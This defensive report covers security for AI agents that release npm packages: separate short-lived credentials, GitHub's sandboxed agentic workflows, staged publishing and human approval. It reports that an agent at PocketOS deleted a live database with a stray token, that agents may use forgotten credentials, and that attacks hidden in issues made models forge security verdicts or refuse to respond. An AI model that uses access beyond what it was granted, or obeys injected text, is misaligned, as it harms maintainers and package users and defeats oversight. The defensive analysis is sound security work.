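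NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. One possible test case is an agent that develops and deploys software. The project would produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk. NIST's cybersecurity centre was still inviting comments in November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August, draws on the responses to describe practices that NIST considers unsafe.

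Both efforts are aimed mainly at organisations with security staff. The volunteers who maintain many popular packages are not the main audience of either.

GitHub can enforce its advice. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the company's system for agentic workflows, which runs coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot and applies strict limits by default to every workflow built with it. These limits don't affect projects that run agents in other ways, but npm's publishing rules apply to everyone who publishes there.

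Nakibly and Babo's study, which counted hidden attacks on agents, ends with three recommendations. They are not binding, but they are based on attacks that people attempted.

### A separate identity with narrow, short-lived rights

If a release agent uses a maintainer's npm token, npm's records list the maintainer as the publisher of everything the agent releases. An investigator could not tell from those records whether the maintainer, the agent or a thief made a release. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and operators to keep a list of approved agents and block any agent not on it. NIST adds that an agent's identity should stay linked to the person or system that operates it, so that someone remains accountable.

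On npm, the closest equivalent to an agent's own identity is a trusted workflow. However, the registry identifies only the workflow, so it cannot distinguish an agent's release from an ordinary script's if both run in the same publishing job.

The agencies recommend limiting each agent to only the resources, operations and time its task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can do this when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. Those needs are easier to predict for releases than for most work. An agent that fixes bugs may need almost any tool, but a release agent only has to read one repository, build one package and submit it to one registry. A project can give the two tasks to separate agents, as the agencies recommend, and set tight limits on the release agent even if it can't do so for the bug-fixing agent.

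The agencies recommend that credentials expire when the job ends and that systems check an agent's permission each time it acts. In one of their examples, an attacker takes over a component of a customer-support agent and can use the permissions the agent received at start-up, because the agent still relies on them. NIST also suggests using a token that works only with a cryptographic key held by its rightful user. A thief who copies just the token cannot use it, however long it lasts. This safeguard is weaker against malicious code on the agent's own machine, which may be able to use the key as well.

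The agencies would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges. The token held by LiteLLM's agent platform would have broken this rule because it carried the rights of an organisation owner, who can loosen the conditions for a release.

### Keeping secrets from agents that strangers can reach

Nakibly and Babo's first recommendation is to give an agent that reads issues no secrets and no write access beyond its task. An agent that only labels issues may not need a command line. They also recommend keeping secrets out of every job that an outsider's issue or comment can start.

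GitHub assumes that an agent may follow an attacker's instructions, and its system leaves such an agent little to steal or damage:

1. The agent runs in an isolated container. It can read from GitHub but not write to it, and a firewall limits the internet addresses it can reach.
2. Programs outside the container hold the keys to the language model and the tool servers, and forward the agent's requests.
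3. When the agent wants to post a comment or propose a change, another program stores the request without carrying it out.
4. After the agent stops, ordinary code checks the stored requests against the types and numbers that the project allows. It also removes secrets and unwanted content.
5. Only requests that pass these checks go on to the next stage.

GitHub also lists an AI check for threats among the system's output controls.

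These rules would probably have prevented the Cline attack, in which files from the agent's workflow could affect another workflow that held publishing tokens. GitHub acknowledges a tradeoff, because agents that write code need compilers and other programs, and supplying them lets an agent do more. Even without secrets, an agent can misuse its permitted tools, so the system logs activity at each boundary. The outputs GitHub describes are changes on GitHub itself, such as comments and proposed code, so a package release would still need a separate workflow.

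The other two recommendations concern the text that agents read. An agent should check who wrote a note before acting on it, and a project should record permissions with something only maintainers can set, such as a label. Projects should remove hidden text written by outsiders but keep hidden text written by their own members. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, removing all hidden comments stopped every attack that had worked, but it would also break the notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

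Filtering matters even for old issues, because an agent that searches them could still read the attacks hidden there. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. The filter does not affect visible text, such as an issue's title.

### Four grants to one release agent

Suppose Ana wants an agent to release package b, which only e depends on. The table compares four ways to give the agent that right on npm, assuming that nobody has pinned a version and that an attacker has obtained the credential or control of the agent.

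| Grant | Packages the attacker can affect | How long the grant works | Can it change account settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for all of Ana's packages | a, b, c, d and e | Up to 90 days | Not since 31 July 2026 |
| Token for b only | b and e | Up to 90 days | Not since 31 July 2026 |
| Short-lived identity for b's release workflow | b and e | Briefly, but each run gets a new one | No |
| The same workflow, with the right to stage only | None until a person approves, then b and e | Briefly, but each run gets a new one | No |

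Before that date, GitHub let account-wide tokens that skip two-factor authentication change the account's password and email address and generate recovery codes, so an agent with such a token could have locked Ana out of her account.

Limiting the token to package b works well here only because just one other package depends on b. The workflow identity exposes the same packages as that token. It is short-lived, which hinders a thief who copies it but not an attacker who controls the agent.

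Only the last grant keeps a malicious version from reaching anyone until a person has acted. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends this combination of staging and trusted publishing. Ana could also use a stage-only token, but it would last longer than a workflow's identity, and an attacker could use it to change version labels and send people back to an old version with a known flaw.

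According to InfoQ (2026), a package must already exist on npm before anyone can stage a version of it, so Ana would have to publish the first version of a new package some other way.

### Grafana Labs' token broker

Grafana Labs, which has more than a thousand repositories, is an example of these principles in practice. After the May 2026 intrusion, which began with a credential that the company had missed in its clean-up, it introduced a token broker, a central service that issues short-lived, narrowly limited GitHub credentials on request.

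Typically, a job identifies itself to the broker and requests a particular permission, such as writing to one repository. The broker checks its rules and returns a short-lived credential for only that permission. The powerful key that creates these credentials stays with the broker, so malicious code in a job has no long-lived key to copy. The credential that Grafana Labs missed went unused for 60 hours, and a short-lived one would have expired long before then.

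Grafana Labs had already introduced short-lived tokens and separate stores for its secrets after an earlier incident, but a long-lasting credential was still in use in May. Its second attempt was binding on staff, unlike the agencies' advice. The company had frozen non-critical code changes, and it unfroze a repository only after staff had fully reviewed it and moved it to the broker.

A broker concentrates risk because anyone who controls it can issue credentials for everything it serves. LiteLLM's agent platform also kept a powerful GitHub token in one place, and one leaked master key was enough to steal it. A broker therefore needs better protection than any of the jobs that use it. Few volunteers could run one, but trusted publishing gives them much the same service.

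### What narrow credentials do not stop

Bad code can enter a package before the agent publishes it, for example if someone persuades package b's contributors to accept a harmful change or b's build uses a compromised tool. The agent then publishes the bad code using only the rights it should have, and any attestation is valid, as it was at TanStack.

The agencies recommend that organisations allow only approved tools, in versions they regularly check. GitHub pins the Actions in its agentic workflows to exact revisions. This keeps out later changes to an Action, but not bad code that was already in the pinned revision.

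An agent may also find a stronger credential than the one its owner gave it. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may use forgotten credentials to finish its task. PocketOS's agent deleted a live database with a token it happened to have access to. If Ana gives her agent the right to stage b but leaves an account-wide token in a file it can read, the agent effectively has the token's permissions too.

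Misuse can be hard to spot afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made each change. A registry's records would look equally normal if someone misled an approved release agent.

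### Human approval and the number of releases

npm describes staged publishing as a way to require "proof-of-presence", meaning that a person takes part in each release and supplies a second factor. This helps even if Ana never reads the code. If she releases b once a month and finds a version in the queue that she did not ask for, she knows something is wrong. TanStack's maintainers would presumably have been alarmed by 84 unexpected versions.

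Letting an agent decide when to release weakens this signal. Ana would expect versions to appear without her involvement, so an unfamiliar version would no longer be suspicious, and she would have to judge its contents.

If properly checking a package release takes ten minutes, a project that releases 12 packages once a week needs two hours of checking a week. If an agent leads the project to release them daily, that rises to 14 hours a week, which few volunteers could manage.

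Maintainers' attention is also likely to run out. Suppose one version in 10,000 is malicious. A maintainer who approves 84 versions a week would meet a malicious one about every two years and three months, after thousands of harmless ones. People who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one.

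npm makes approval quicker by letting maintainers handle several versions in a batch, as described in npm's *Staged publishing*. This answers the complaint that 12 packages need 12 separate approvals, but it also makes it easier to approve all 12 unread. Each version succeeds or fails separately, and npm does not reverse the successes, so a set of packages that belong together could end up half released.

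The agencies recommend reserving human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. A release meets that test because npm could not immediately delete TanStack's malicious versions once other packages depended on them. Ana could save effort by having the agent combine small changes into one weekly release and stage urgent fixes separately. NIST also mentions plans that a person approves in advance, after which the agent asks for fewer approvals. Such plans work better for the steps before a release than for the release itself, because a plan approved beforehand cannot show what the finished package contains.

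The agencies say that people, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. A project also has to decide who can approve a release. GitHub lets any maintainer with publishing rights approve a staged npm version, so an attacker has to deceive only one of them. Private registries can be stricter. With Verdaccio's *Staged publishing*, a company can let developers propose releases but allow only its release managers to approve them.

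Approval also depends on keeping the second factor away from the agent. According to NIST, agents can ask users for information while they work, and these requests could be for credentials. If Ana types a security code into the agent's window to finish a release, she has taken part in the release without checking it. She should approve the version herself on npm's website, ideally from a device the agent cannot use.

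### What agents could do better than volunteers

Agents can check far more updates than most volunteers have time to read. In one log collected by Khelifi and colleagues, an agent at Home Assistant, a home automation project, compared two versions of a dependency to look for security problems, then posted its verdict.

However, about 32% of the runs with usable logs in that collection failed, although the runs covered many kinds of task and some failures came from outside the agent, such as a model provider rejecting a login. A project that relies on an agent's check should therefore stop if the check returns no verdict. The agencies likewise recommend that agents stop and call a person when uncertain.

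Agents can also respond at any hour. An automated monitor flagged the unauthorised Cline release after 14 minutes, but almost eight hours passed before Cline replaced it. With a stage-only npm token, an agent could have deprecated the bad version and moved the label for the newest release back to the previous version. Most new users would then have received safe code, without the agent needing the right to publish. The same power to move labels is a risk if an attacker has the token.

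The case for letting agents rotate credentials is weaker. An agent could search logs and configuration files for credentials that a team forgot, then test whether old credentials still work. Such a test could have exposed the mistakes at Cline and LiteLLM, although an ordinary script could also run it on a list of old tokens. None of the guidance includes evidence that agents rotate credentials faster or more completely than people do.

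npm's rules also prevent an agent from doing the whole job alone, because creating or deleting a token now requires a second factor. If npm made an exception, the agent would regain the power over accounts that npm has just removed from tokens. Short-lived credentials avoid much of the problem because they expire without anyone's help.

The guidance differs on whether agents may approve one another's work. The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions of moderate risk, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Nakibly and Babo argue that a model's verdict alone should never be enough to pass a security gate, because an attacker can influence it. In their tests, the smallest model complied with four of the eight attacks designed to forge a verdict.

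A project can reduce this risk by letting the checking agent block a release but not approve one. Somebody who deceives the agent into passing a bad version would still have to get it past Ana. However, outsiders could delay a release by using hidden text to make the agent refuse to respond. In the same tests, two of the stronger models gave no answer to 16 and 22 of the 43 attacks. Ana therefore needs to be able to overrule the agent when a fix is urgent.
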